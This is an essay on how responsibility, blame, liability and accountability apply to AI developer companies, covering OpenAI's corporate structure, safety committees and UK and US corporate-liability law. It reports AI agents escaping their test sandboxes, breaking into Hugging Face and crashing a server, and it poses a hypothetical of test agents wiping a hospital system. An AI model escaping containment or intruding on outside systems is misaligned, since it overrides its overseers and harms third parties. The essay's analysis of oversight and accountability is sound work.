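# Responsibility of AI developer organisations for safety commitments and incidents

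## What is meant by responsibility, blame, liability and accountability

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Asking who is responsible for such an event combines several questions: what caused the break-in, whose job it was to contain the agents, who deserves blame, who has to pay for the damage, and who must explain what happened and to whom. The answers can be different people and companies, and some of the questions may have no answer.

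The same questions arise for all AI developers, the organisations that train and release AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They arise when a developer's systems cause harm, or when it breaks a public promise about safety, even if no harm follows. Most of the terms used to answer them are older than AI.

### Five senses of responsibility

A common starting point is the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that was his job. He drank every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he held the winter storms responsible. He was rumoured to be insane, but his doctors considered him responsible for his actions. A criminal court found him responsible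 for his negligence, a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he remained morally responsible for the deaths. Hart sorted these uses into four kinds: role, causal, liability (legal or moral) and capacity, meaning the mental powers a person needs before blame or punishment makes sense.

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt Hart's list to AI systems. They keep causal, role and legal responsibility, add moral responsibility as a separate sense, and attach conditions to each. They assume that individuals, and the people who make up institutions, have capacity. Accountability, as scholars of public administration use the word, is a fifth sense.

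Causal responsibility is the broadest of these. A party is causally responsible for an outcome if it was one of the causes, even if it was not the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a criterion that lawyers call NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under it, something is a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. Storms and AI agents can both be causes in this sense. The Hugging Face break-in probably had many causes, including the agents' own actions, the design of the test and whatever security flaws the agents exploited. Listing causes does little to establish fault, but NHS England, which runs the English health service, still advises its patient-safety investigators not to write "cause" because readers take it to imply blame. Porter and colleagues think this is overcautious,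 because causing something is only one of the conditions for being at fault.

Responsibility for a task, which Hart called role-responsibility, is forward-looking. It consists of the jobs and duties that come with a position, such as a captain's duty to his passengers or a safety engineer's duty to check a system before release. Hart thought the word suited duties that need care over a long period, and he would not have used it for a soldier told to pick up one piece of litter. Porter and colleagues offer four criteria for assigning a task properly: someone has stated it clearly, it suits the context, the person can do it, and it does not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of a conflict is an engineer who cannot make the product safe and also deliver it on time as ordered. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a task may also belong to nobody, to two parties at once, or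 to someone who has never heard about it. People who later look for someone to blame may then find that no one had the job.

Blame is the judgement that a party did wrong and is at fault for it. According to Porter and colleagues, it takes two steps. First, the event must be the party's own doing, meaning that the party was a cause of it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Second, the party must have fallen short of a moral duty, or of the ordinary standard of care and respect for others. With AI systems, the conditions of control and foresight are the hardest to apply, because engineers train the systems to reach goals without specifying how, and so know less about what the systems will do.

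Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair harm or undergo punishment, and its conditions vary by branch of law. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a crime usually requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind (intention, knowledge or recklessness). Negligence, the most common ground for private claims over accidents, requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of the kind the duty covers. Some liability does not require fault. Under strict liability, a party pays for harm however careful it was, as manufacturers may for defective products. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

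Accountability is a relation between two parties. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as holding between an actor, who must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can question the actor and pass judgement, and at whose hands or through whose findings the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, a regulator, a parliament or a journalist. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences, though they need not actually follow, and for him openness alone is not enough. That bears on what developers do after an incident. OpenAI (2026) announced the break-in on 21 July and said eight days later that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, were working with it on an assessment of how the models had behaved. Such a step gives the public information. Whether it amounts to accountability in Bovens's sense depends on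 whether anyone who reads the assessment can press OpenAI further and make it bear a cost. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for something different, namely deserving blame.)

The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, also includes "virtue responsibility", or how trustworthy a person or organisation is. Hart had treated this use as a branch of role-responsibility. Boxer, in Pulman's volume, objects that a parent who is not responsible is irresponsible, whereas someone who is not responsible for a task merely does not have that task. She seems right, and her point helps to explain why a developer's reputation for caution does not settle who answers for a particular event, since a careful company can cause harm and a careless one can be innocent of a given accident.

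A party can be liable without being to blame. Suppose a delivery firm trains and supervises its drivers well, but one of them runs a red light on her round and injures a cyclist. The driver is to blame. The firm has done nothing wrong, yet it is vicariously liable and will probably pay. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, while *What's my role?* holds that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. The two claims are compatible because someone's wrongdoing must have caused the injury, but that person need not be the party that pays.

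In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only party to bear criminal liability, because prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but cite the case as an example of a "liability sink", in which the person nearest the accident absorbs liability that others may deserve at least as much. The lack of charges means that the company bore no criminal liability, but it does not determine how much blame the company deserves for building too few safeguards into the car or for a weak safety culture.

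### What kind of thing a developer is

A developer is normally a company, and a company is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cedric Kushner Promotions, Ltd. v. Don King* (2001), the basic purpose of incorporation is to create an entity distinct from the people who founded it, own it or work for it. This holds even when a single employee owns the whole company. A claim against a developer is therefore separate from a claim against its chief executive. Legal personality does not show that a company can also deserve blame. Porter and colleagues report that most philosophers think institutions are moral agents, but themselves assume that an institution's agency ultimately reduces to that of its members.

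A large developer is often several legal persons, and the separation between them matters as much as the separation between the company and its staff. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Cross-border guide to parent company liability for foreign subsidiaries* (2021) explains that a parent company in the United States is generally not liable for what its subsidiaries do. To hold the parent liable, a claimant must show that the subsidiary acted as the parent's agent or was its "alter ego", roughly a company separate in name only. The law firm describes this threshold as high.

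OpenAI is an example of such a chain. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC since a restructuring in October 2025. PBC stands for public benefit corporation. Under the Delaware Code, this is a for-profit company whose managers must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit.

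These two have limited liability companies below them that outsiders seldom hear of. Florida sued on 1 June 2026 over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) lists five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants.

| Entity | Legal form (all from Delaware) | Role, as the Florida Attorney General alleges it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (formerly OpenAI, Inc.) | Nonprofit corporation | Parent that governs the whole organisation, sets its safety mission and publishes the specifications for how its models should behave |
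| OpenAI Group PBC | Public benefit corporation | Main for-profit entity, which builds, markets and distributes the products |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Limited liability company | Subsidiary of Group PBC that owns and controls the core intellectual property |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | Limited liability company | Direct parent of OpCo |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Limited liability company | Subsidiary of Group PBC that develops and sells ChatGPT and manages its subscriptions |

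These roles are a plaintiff's allegations, which the Attorney General sets out to show that a Florida court has power over each defendant. The state relies on what Group PBC and OpCo do, the Foundation's task of governing the others, Holdings' ownership of the technology and profit from it, and Global's benefit from the work of its subsidiary. But benefiting from something is not one of the five senses of responsibility, and the general rule on parent companies weighs against treating Global as liable on that ground alone. Elsewhere the complaint groups all five defendants together as "OpenAI", as most people do, but a court may have to consider them separately.

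The Foundation also has more control over Group PBC than its shareholding would normally give it. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of Group PBC, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors the remaining 47%. According to OpenAI, the Foundation's control comes from special rights to appoint all of Group PBC's directors and to replace them at any time. The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across all the entities, also belongs to the Foundation. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, interprets the new terms as giving the Foundation approval rights over safety decisions, including the power to halt the release of a model.

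The people on the two boards are nevertheless largely the same. At the restructuring, every Foundation director also joined Group PBC's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends as a non-voting observer. OpenAI said that within a year a second director would sit only on the Foundation's board. When a director sits on both boards, it may be hard to tell which entity she was acting for when she learned of a danger or decided to accept it. The claim that "OpenAI was responsible" for the Hugging Face incident is therefore incomplete, because one entity may have employed the staff who ran the test, another may have owned the models, and the Foundation's committee had the task of overseeing safety.

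### Safety commitments and safety frameworks

Developers have also taken on responsibilities by making safety commitments, which are public promises to test, secure, report on or hold back their models. The first large set came in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House. The second came in May 2024, when sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit agreed to publish safety frameworks; four more have joined since. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it measures and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a danger such as cyberattack must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them while still in development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier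 AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework by December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, and eight name conditions for halting development.

All twelve frameworks include what METR classes as accountability, meaning an intention to set up internal or external oversight. This is much weaker than accountability in Bovens's sense, because an overseer may have no power to impose consequences. All twelve also include provisions for their own revision. A framework therefore assigns tasks, and a developer that ignores its own framework may deserve blame, but neither of these makes the developer liable. Legislation can change that. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

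Disputes about developers therefore tend to depend on three questions. The first is when the organisation itself is responsible for an act or a broken promise, and when only people inside it are. The second is how the organisation's responsibility lasts when staff leave, boards rewrite frameworks, or a nonprofit becomes the parent of a public benefit corporation. The third is who can enforce that responsibility, and what power they have to make the developer answer.

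## Whether a company can be blamed as distinct from its staff

People who blame OpenAI for the Hugging Face break-in may be using the company's name as shorthand for particular engineers, managers or directors they think were at fault. Or they may mean that OpenAI itself was at fault, and would be even if nobody inside it had done anything seriously wrong. The second claim requires the company to be a group agent, an organisation that forms judgements and acts on them through its own procedures, so that its view can differ from its members' views. It also requires the company to be the kind of agent that can deserve blame, since some agents, such as cats, act on their own view of the world but can't deserve blame. Alzola finds early versions of the idea in Bishop Butler's sermons and Kant's *Perpetual Peace*, but dates the modern debate to a 1979 article by the American philosopher Peter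 French.

### How a decision structure makes an act the company's

French's article, "The Corporation as a Moral Person", starts from Donald Davidson's account of action. According to Davidson, a person is the agent of an event if there is a true description of it under which they acted intentionally. Most events have several true descriptions. For example, a director who raises her hand at a meeting is moving her arm, casting a vote and perhaps helping to approve a loan. French argues that some events can also be truly described as something the company did for its own reasons.

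French argues that an act is the company's own when it went through the company's internal decision structure. This structure consists of a chart of positions and levels, which sets out who may decide what, and a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's. Some rules are procedural, such as who must sign. Others come from company policy and determine which reasons count as the company's. When staff act in their positions and follow the rules, the structure combines their separate acts and intentions into a single corporate decision. French's example was Gulf Oil's decision to join a uranium cartel. The executives who voted for it may each have had a private motive, but the company's reason was the business reason that fitted its policy.

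The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI promised in return for the state not objecting to its restructuring. Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel at OpenAI OpCo, signed it "on behalf of OpenAI, Inc.", the nonprofit parent. The nonprofit therefore made the promises, whatever Hwang personally thought of the terms.

Manuel Velasquez, in "Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do" (1983), accepts that companies have such rules but denies that the rules make a company the originator of any act. He holds that a wrongful act belongs to whoever formed the intention and carried it out through bodily movements under their direct control. Since only employees have that control over their bodies, he argues, the act always originates with a person.

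Christian List and Philip Pettit reply in *Group Agency* (2011) that control can exist at two levels at once. When water boils in a closed flask, the glass may crack because one molecule hits a weak spot, but the boiling is also a cause because it made such a hit nearly certain. A developer can likewise arrange its jobs so that once a model passes its release checks, somebody will publish it, whoever is on duty. The company then controls whether someone will publish the model, even though each engineer controls whether she does it herself. This seems a good answer for routine decisions made by replaceable staff. It is much weaker when a company's founder makes the large decisions himself, since a different founder might well have decided otherwise.

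David Rönnegard rejects the idea that a company can have intentions. In *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015), he argues that a moral agent must be able to form intentions and act on them autonomously. A procedure produces a decision only when people choose to apply it, and any of them could refuse. On his view, what French calls the company's intention is just the intentions of its members.

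Other critics, including John Danley, have complained that people in companies often don't make decisions the way the formal structure describes. Two executives may agree on a release date privately, then have the committee record a more acceptable reason in its minutes. French can say that the company's reason is whatever the structure produced, but in this case the structure produced only the record. His argument therefore applies to fewer corporate decisions than it first appears to.

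### When a committee's view differs from its members' views

List and Pettit use a puzzle called the discursive dilemma to argue that a group's view cannot always be the view that most of its members hold. If it always were, Rönnegard's argument would be hard to answer.

Suppose that a developer has a release committee with three members. The company's rule is that the committee must hold a model back if the model has crossed a danger threshold and its safeguards are inadequate. Otherwise the committee must release it. The members study the evidence and reach these views:

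| | Has the model crossed the threshold? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should the committee hold the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | No (2 to 1) |

All three members have applied the rule correctly to their own beliefs. But if the committee decides each question by majority vote, it finds that the model is dangerous and the safeguards are inadequate, and then releases the model in breach of the rule. No member holds that combination of views.

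The committee can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two factual questions and applying the rule to the answers, which leads it to hold the model. It can also vote only on whether to hold, which leads it to release. List and Pettit proved that when questions are logically connected in this way, no voting procedure can accept every consistent combination of members' views, give every member equal weight, settle each question by the same method using only members' views on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. A group that wants to be consistent has to give up one of these conditions. Usually it derives some later answers from earlier ones, so its view on a question may differ from what most members think.

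This is a fair reply to Rönnegard. If the committee votes on the factual questions, it holds back a model that only A wants to hold back. The members' views and the rule together explain that decision, but it cannot simply be what a majority intended.

The implications for blame are less clear. Suppose the committee votes on all three questions and releases the model, which does serious harm because it was dangerous and its safeguards were poor. B was wrong about the safeguards and C was wrong about the danger. If each made a reasonable mistake on the evidence, perhaps neither deserves blame for it. But the committee had answered both questions correctly and acted against its own answers. A victim could make that complaint about the committee, though not about any member's reasoning. If the committee had voted only on the release, its decisions would not conflict, and the victim would have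 to complain instead that the procedure ignored what the members had worked out.

The gap is wider in a variation where the company releases a model only if its capability tests are satisfactory, its safeguards work and its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are safe from theft. A doubts the tests, B doubts the safeguards and C doubts the security. Each condition still passes by two votes to one, so a committee that votes condition by condition releases a model that all three members would have held back. If harm follows, all three can truthfully say they thought the release was a mistake.

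Garrett (1989) uses the name "unredistributable corporate moral responsibility" for the claim that some of a company's responsibility cannot be passed down to individuals even in principle. French and Patricia Werhane had each defended this claim. French used it as indirect evidence that companies are moral persons, and Werhane made it a main step in her argument that they are secondary moral agents. Garrett rejects the claim and thinks the cases offered for it come from a combined weakness of will among the people involved.

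John Hasnas goes further in "The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit" (2017) and denies that there is a gap to fill. He argues that if everyone acted reasonably, the harm was a misfortune, and wanting to blame someone doesn't mean that anyone did wrong. If some people acted badly, they can take the blame. The three-member committee example gives him some support, since A, B and C could have compared their conclusions before the model went out, and somebody chose the voting rule. But the members may never have seen one another's answers, and the person who wrote the rule may have had no reason to expect this result. The dilemma shows that a group can hold a view of its own, but whether the group deserves blame for acting on that view depends on what else blame requires.

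### Pettit's conditions for holding an agent responsible

In "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007), Pettit sets three conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible:

1. The agent faces a choice that matters morally, between options that could be good or bad, right or wrong.

2. The agent has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge those options.

3. The agent has the control it needs to choose on the basis of that judgement.

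An agent that wholly lacks judgement or control is exempt from blame. An agent that partly lacks either may have an excuse, which reduces the blame it deserves.

Pettit thinks that companies can meet all three conditions for blame. A developer deciding whether to release a model that might help someone build a weapon faces a moral choice. It can judge that choice if its members can vote on moral questions as they do on commercial ones, and nothing about a company prevents this. It has control if it can arrange its staff's jobs so that they carry out its decisions, which is the point of Pettit's example of the boiling flask. A later essay, *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, groups companies with clubs, churches, universities and states as organisations that count as agents, and contrasts them with informal groups. Passengers on a train, for example, face moral choices individually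 but have no way to form a judgement together.

These conditions concern thought and control, not feeling. Amy Sepinwall, in "Blame, Emotion, and the Corporation" (2017), regards that as a serious omission. When people blame someone, they judge that person to be at fault and also want them to feel guilty about it. Companies cannot feel anything, so on her view a company is not a proper target of blame, however well its committees reason. The usual comparison is with a psychopath who knows the moral rules but is unmoved by them. Many philosophers doubt that such a person is fully open to blame.

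Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply in "Corporate Crocodile Tears?" (2017) that what matters about guilt is the role it plays in judgement and action. A guilty person judges that she acted wrongly and from insufficient concern for others, becomes disposed to apologise and repair the damage, and tries to act differently. On their view, a company can have states that play the same role in its decisions, even though it does not consciously experience them. Stephanie Collins gives feeling a larger role in *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023). She treats an organisation as a material object whose members are its parts, and argues that what members feel in their roles can count as the organisation's feeling. If the head of safety feels guilty in that role about a release, some of that guilt may be the company's.

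OpenAI's account of its changes after July 2026 suggests how hard corporate guilt would be to recognise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the Hugging Face incident as a reason not to rely on sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated environment) alone. It reports that OpenAI paused training, decided to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and monitors most uses of frontier models, including all internal uses in which the model has tools. Changed practice and a willingness to make sacrifices are part of what Björnsson and Hess look for. But a company could learn that a safeguard failed without judging that it was wrong to depend on it, and might make the same changes because it faces regulators and lawsuits. Its later behaviour, when caution is expensive and fewer people are watching, would be better evidence.

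People can fake remorse too, so the difficulty of recognising guilt is not a special reason against blaming companies. Sepinwall's objection is harder to dismiss if blame is essentially an attempt to produce a feeling. But if blame is mainly a demand that a wrongdoer admit the wrong, repair it and change, Björnsson and Hess seem to answer the objection adequately, and Collins's more ambitious claim about feeling is unnecessary.

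### Liability without moral agency

Someone could accept every objection so far and still want companies to pay for the harm they cause. On this middle view, a company is a useful party to hold liable even though it is not a moral agent, and the case for liability doesn't depend on whether it has intentions or feels guilty. A company has more money than its staff, and it is usually better placed than a victim to prevent the next accident. Making it pay also gives its managers a reason to look for dangers that no single employee would otherwise have to think about.

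The view also offers an explanation of why people make moral judgements about companies. In a dissertation on French, Axeman asks whether these judgements show that people regard companies as moral persons, or whether people make them to get companies to accept causal or compensatory responsibility. She also considers whether the judgements are really about the managers who made the decisions, or about the company and those managers together.

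Pettit also gives a practical argument for holding companies responsible, which relates to their moral agency. Parents hold children responsible somewhat before they are fully fit for it, and this helps the children become fitter. Holding a company responsible may likewise push its members to set up procedures for taking complaints seriously. He adds that if companies could never be blamed, people would have an incentive to organise harmful projects so that only the company was responsible and nobody could be blamed. Hasnas objects that punishing a company harms shareholders and staff who did nothing wrong.

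The middle view may be all that the victims of accidents need, but it handles broken promises less well. If a developer promises to test a model in a certain way and does not, and the model turns out to be harmless, there is no damage to compensate and perhaps no law that applies. People still think the developer did something wrong. If only individuals can deserve blame, that complaint has to be about whoever made or broke the promise, and in a large company it may be hard to find anyone who did both. Group agency therefore matters more for safety commitments than for most accidents.

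### The safety bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee, led by Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, to make recommendations to the full board. Altman left the committee later that year. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, it became an independent oversight committee of the board, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and could, alongside the full board, delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

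The 2025 restructuring turned these arrangements into commitments to two states. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, Group PBC must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require precautions or stop a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. OpenAI must notify the Attorney General before materially changing the committee's authority.

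According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Group PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. This is close to French's claim that policy settles which reasons are the company's. A director who voted to release a dangerous model to raise the share price would be acting on a reason that the structure excludes. The rule would be easy to evade, since a director can give a mission-based reason for almost any release. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 update* (2026) adds that OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" question, so outsiders cannot tell when the rule applies.

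OpenAI's safety framework separates the two questions that divided the invented committee. A staff body called the Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. In principle, what must happen then follows from the rule, as it does when a committee votes on the factual questions. The Safety and Security Committee can still stop a model that passes, which adds caution to the procedure. Little is public about how its members reach their decisions. In an interview reported in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. But Not For Private Gain reports that, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests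 for more data had caused delays on many other occasions, and that it had met no resistance.

The committee meets Pettit's condition of facing a moral choice and, on paper, his condition of having control over that choice. It is less clear that it has the access to evidence he also requires. Kolter is entitled to whatever safety information Group PBC's directors get. But the members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company.

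This matters for the Hugging Face incident. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had any part in these decisions or had heard of the earlier containment failures. If the committee knew and did nothing, it can be blamed, and perhaps its members can be too. If nobody told the committee, it has an excuse, but OpenAI as a whole has a weaker one because the company decides what information and staff its overseers receive.

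The committee's role is still not fully defined in the process that followed the incident. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its determinations at each stage of a model's development "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee, so some decisions could be made without either body looking at them.

The overlap between the two boards also raises doubts about whether the Foundation can judge independently. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described its directors as largely deferring to Altman. List and Pettit's account suggests that the same people can form two group agents if they follow different rules in each. The rules do differ here, but the directors may not keep them apart in practice. They must take annual training in the duties they owe to each board, and the memorandum assigns that training to outside lawyers and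 the chief compliance officer of Group PBC, the company the Foundation is supposed to oversee.

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and US government adviser who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and the committee. He attends Group PBC's board only as a non-voting observer, which appears to satisfy Delaware's condition that two Foundation directors be off the company's board by late October. California's version refers to a "current" director, which might mean someone already on the Foundation's board in 2025. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI developers in general, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge them by verifiable behaviour and results.

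Some of the strongest criticism of OpenAI concerns its culture. California sued the company in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, who alleges an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. David Robinson, a safety lead who resigned, had made a similar charge. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that he wrote that AI companies need enough layers of protection that one person's error cannot cause a catastrophe. Both complaints are about the company, although neither depends on a formal decision. French's theory has trouble with them because a habit of rushing is not something anyone formally decides. Pettit's conditions handle them better, because a company that can see that its staff rush, and can slow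 them down, is open to blame if it does not. Velasquez would presumably answer that a culture is only what managers reward and tolerate, and that those managers are identifiable individuals.

Anthropic gave individuals more of the decision. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since rewritten, the chief executive and a member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether Anthropic could deploy it. The officer also had to handle reports of noncompliance with the policy and tell the board about serious cases. With two people deciding, a result that no one involved supports is much less likely, and an outsider who objects to a release knows whom to ask about it. French would still call the decision Anthropic's, because the officer's authority to make it comes from a position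 the company created. Hasnas could fairly ask what blaming the company adds to blaming the chief executive and the officer.

Under the arrangement Anthropic described publicly in 2023, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has no general power to halt a release, unlike OpenAI's committee. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a share of its directors that was to grow over time to a majority. The Trust might deserve blame for keeping directors it knew to be reckless, but hardly for a single bad launch that it had no power to stop. Its control over the board is also conditional, since a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

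## When an employee's act counts as the company's act

Most of what a developer's staff do never comes before a board or committee. Engineers change settings, merge code and restart tests on their own judgement, sometimes against company rules. Courts use rules of attribution to decide whether such an act counts as the company's. These rules differ between countries and between civil and criminal law, so the same act can count as the company's under one rule but only the engineer's under another.

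Suppose an engineer is running a cyber evaluation, a test of how well a model can attack computer systems. A network filter keeps the test agents off the internet, but it also slows them down, and the results are due on Friday. On Wednesday night she switches the filter off. Company policy forbids this, and she asks nobody. She knows the agents might attack outside computers and takes the chance. One of them breaks into a hospital's booking system and wipes it. The hospital wants compensation, and prosecutors are thinking about charging the company. Assume that the engineer was negligent and that her recklessness amounts to a computer crime. (Whether the law could treat the AI agent itself like an employee is a separate question.)

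### Vicarious liability and its extension to crime

Vicarious liability makes the hospital's claim for compensation fairly easy, because the company can be liable for the engineer's negligence even if it was not negligent itself. The company's best defence is that she was acting outside the scope of her employment.

According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or act under the employer's control. They are outside it when they act independently, without intending to serve any purpose of the employer. English courts ask whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do that it can fairly be treated as part of the job.

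An act can fall within the scope of an employee's job even if the employer has forbidden it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the company had told its drivers not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver did so anyway and overturned a competitor's bus. The company was liable because he was doing his job, driving, in a forbidden way. Similarly, the engineer's job was to run the evaluation, and she switched off the filter to finish it on time, so the developer would almost certainly have to pay.

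A company would probably not have to pay for harm an employee caused in order to hurt the company. Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, resented being disciplined and posted the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. He had the data because his job was to pass it to outside auditors. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than his employer's business.

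American federal courts apply much the same rule to crimes. The rule originated in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *New York Cent. R. R. v. United States* (1909). The railway's traffic managers had given sugar shippers rebates that the Elkins Act prohibited. The company objected that convicting it would punish innocent shareholders. The Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that the company had given these managers authority over rates and profited from how they used it. The Court also thought Congress could hardly control the railways if companies were immune from punishment.

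Federal courts later extended the principle to crimes in general. A company is usually guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and intends, at least in part, to benefit the company. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a Hilton hotel threatened to take business away from a supplier that would not contribute to a local association. His managers had told him not to do this, and he said he had acted out of personal pique. The appeals court still upheld Hilton's conviction.

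Under this rule the developer is guilty of the engineer's computer crime, because she was trying to finish the developer's evaluation on time. Its written policy is no defence, though prosecutors may consider it when deciding whether to bring charges, and judges when setting a fine. The rule is therefore a poor guide to blame, because it makes a developer that trained the engineer well and put reasonable barriers in her way just as guilty as one whose managers routinely ignored the filter.

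### The directing mind

English criminal courts took a much narrower view. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheap packs and charged a customer the full price. The manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco could avoid conviction if the offence was the fault of "another person" and the company itself had taken proper care. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds counted as another person. Under the court's test, which lawyers call the identification doctrine, only the company's "directing mind and will" counts as the company. That normally means the directors and anyone the board has given full control over part of its functions.

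The engineer is far below that level, so on this test the developer is not guilty of her crime. If the developer were a start-up and its founder, who ran the evaluations, had switched off the filter, the company would be guilty. The doctrine favours large firms because the more layers of management a company has, the less likely it is that a director personally commits the crime. It may even reward directors for staying away from the details. The UK government's *Factsheet* (2023) on reforming the doctrine gave large, complex companies as a particular reason for changing it.

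Prosecutors ran into this problem when they charged Barclays over its fund-raising from Qatari investors in 2008. They relied on the conduct of senior people, including the bank's chief executive. According to Fieldfisher's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, the court required proof that these people had "entire autonomy" over the deal, including the final signature. They did not have it, so the case against the bank failed. If a chief executive is not senior enough, the doctrine will seldom make a large developer liable.

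### The senior-manager rule

Parliament's first response was the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, describes it as Parliament's first significant change to the common-law principles of corporate criminal liability. Under section 196 (*Attributing criminal liability for economic crimes to certain bodies*), a company was guilty if a senior manager committed a listed economic crime, such as fraud, while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The section was not meant to cover computer misuse by an engineer.

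The rule now covers every kind of offence. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which replaced section 196, came into force on 29 June 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability*, 2026). The law firm Willkie includes computer misuse and data protection among the offences that can now make a company guilty, and both are relevant to AI developers.

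Who counts as a senior manager depends on what they do. According to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the definition is likely to cover people who play a significant role in deciding how all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities are run, and those who actually manage or control such activities. The developer would probably be guilty too if the engineer's head of testing had told her to switch off the filter, and so shared in her crime, but probably not if she had acted alone. But Osborne Clarke stress that influence matters more than job title, so prosecutors could argue that a fairly junior-sounding researcher is a senior manager if she in practice controls how a developer tests all its models.

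Defence lawyers have complained about how much the rule leaves out. Red Lion Chambers' *Red Lion Fraud Breakfast Summary Note* (2026) lists four missing limits:

- The misconduct need not be strictly business-related.
- The company need not benefit.
- Good preventive procedures are no defence.
- The rule is not confined to crimes that require intent.

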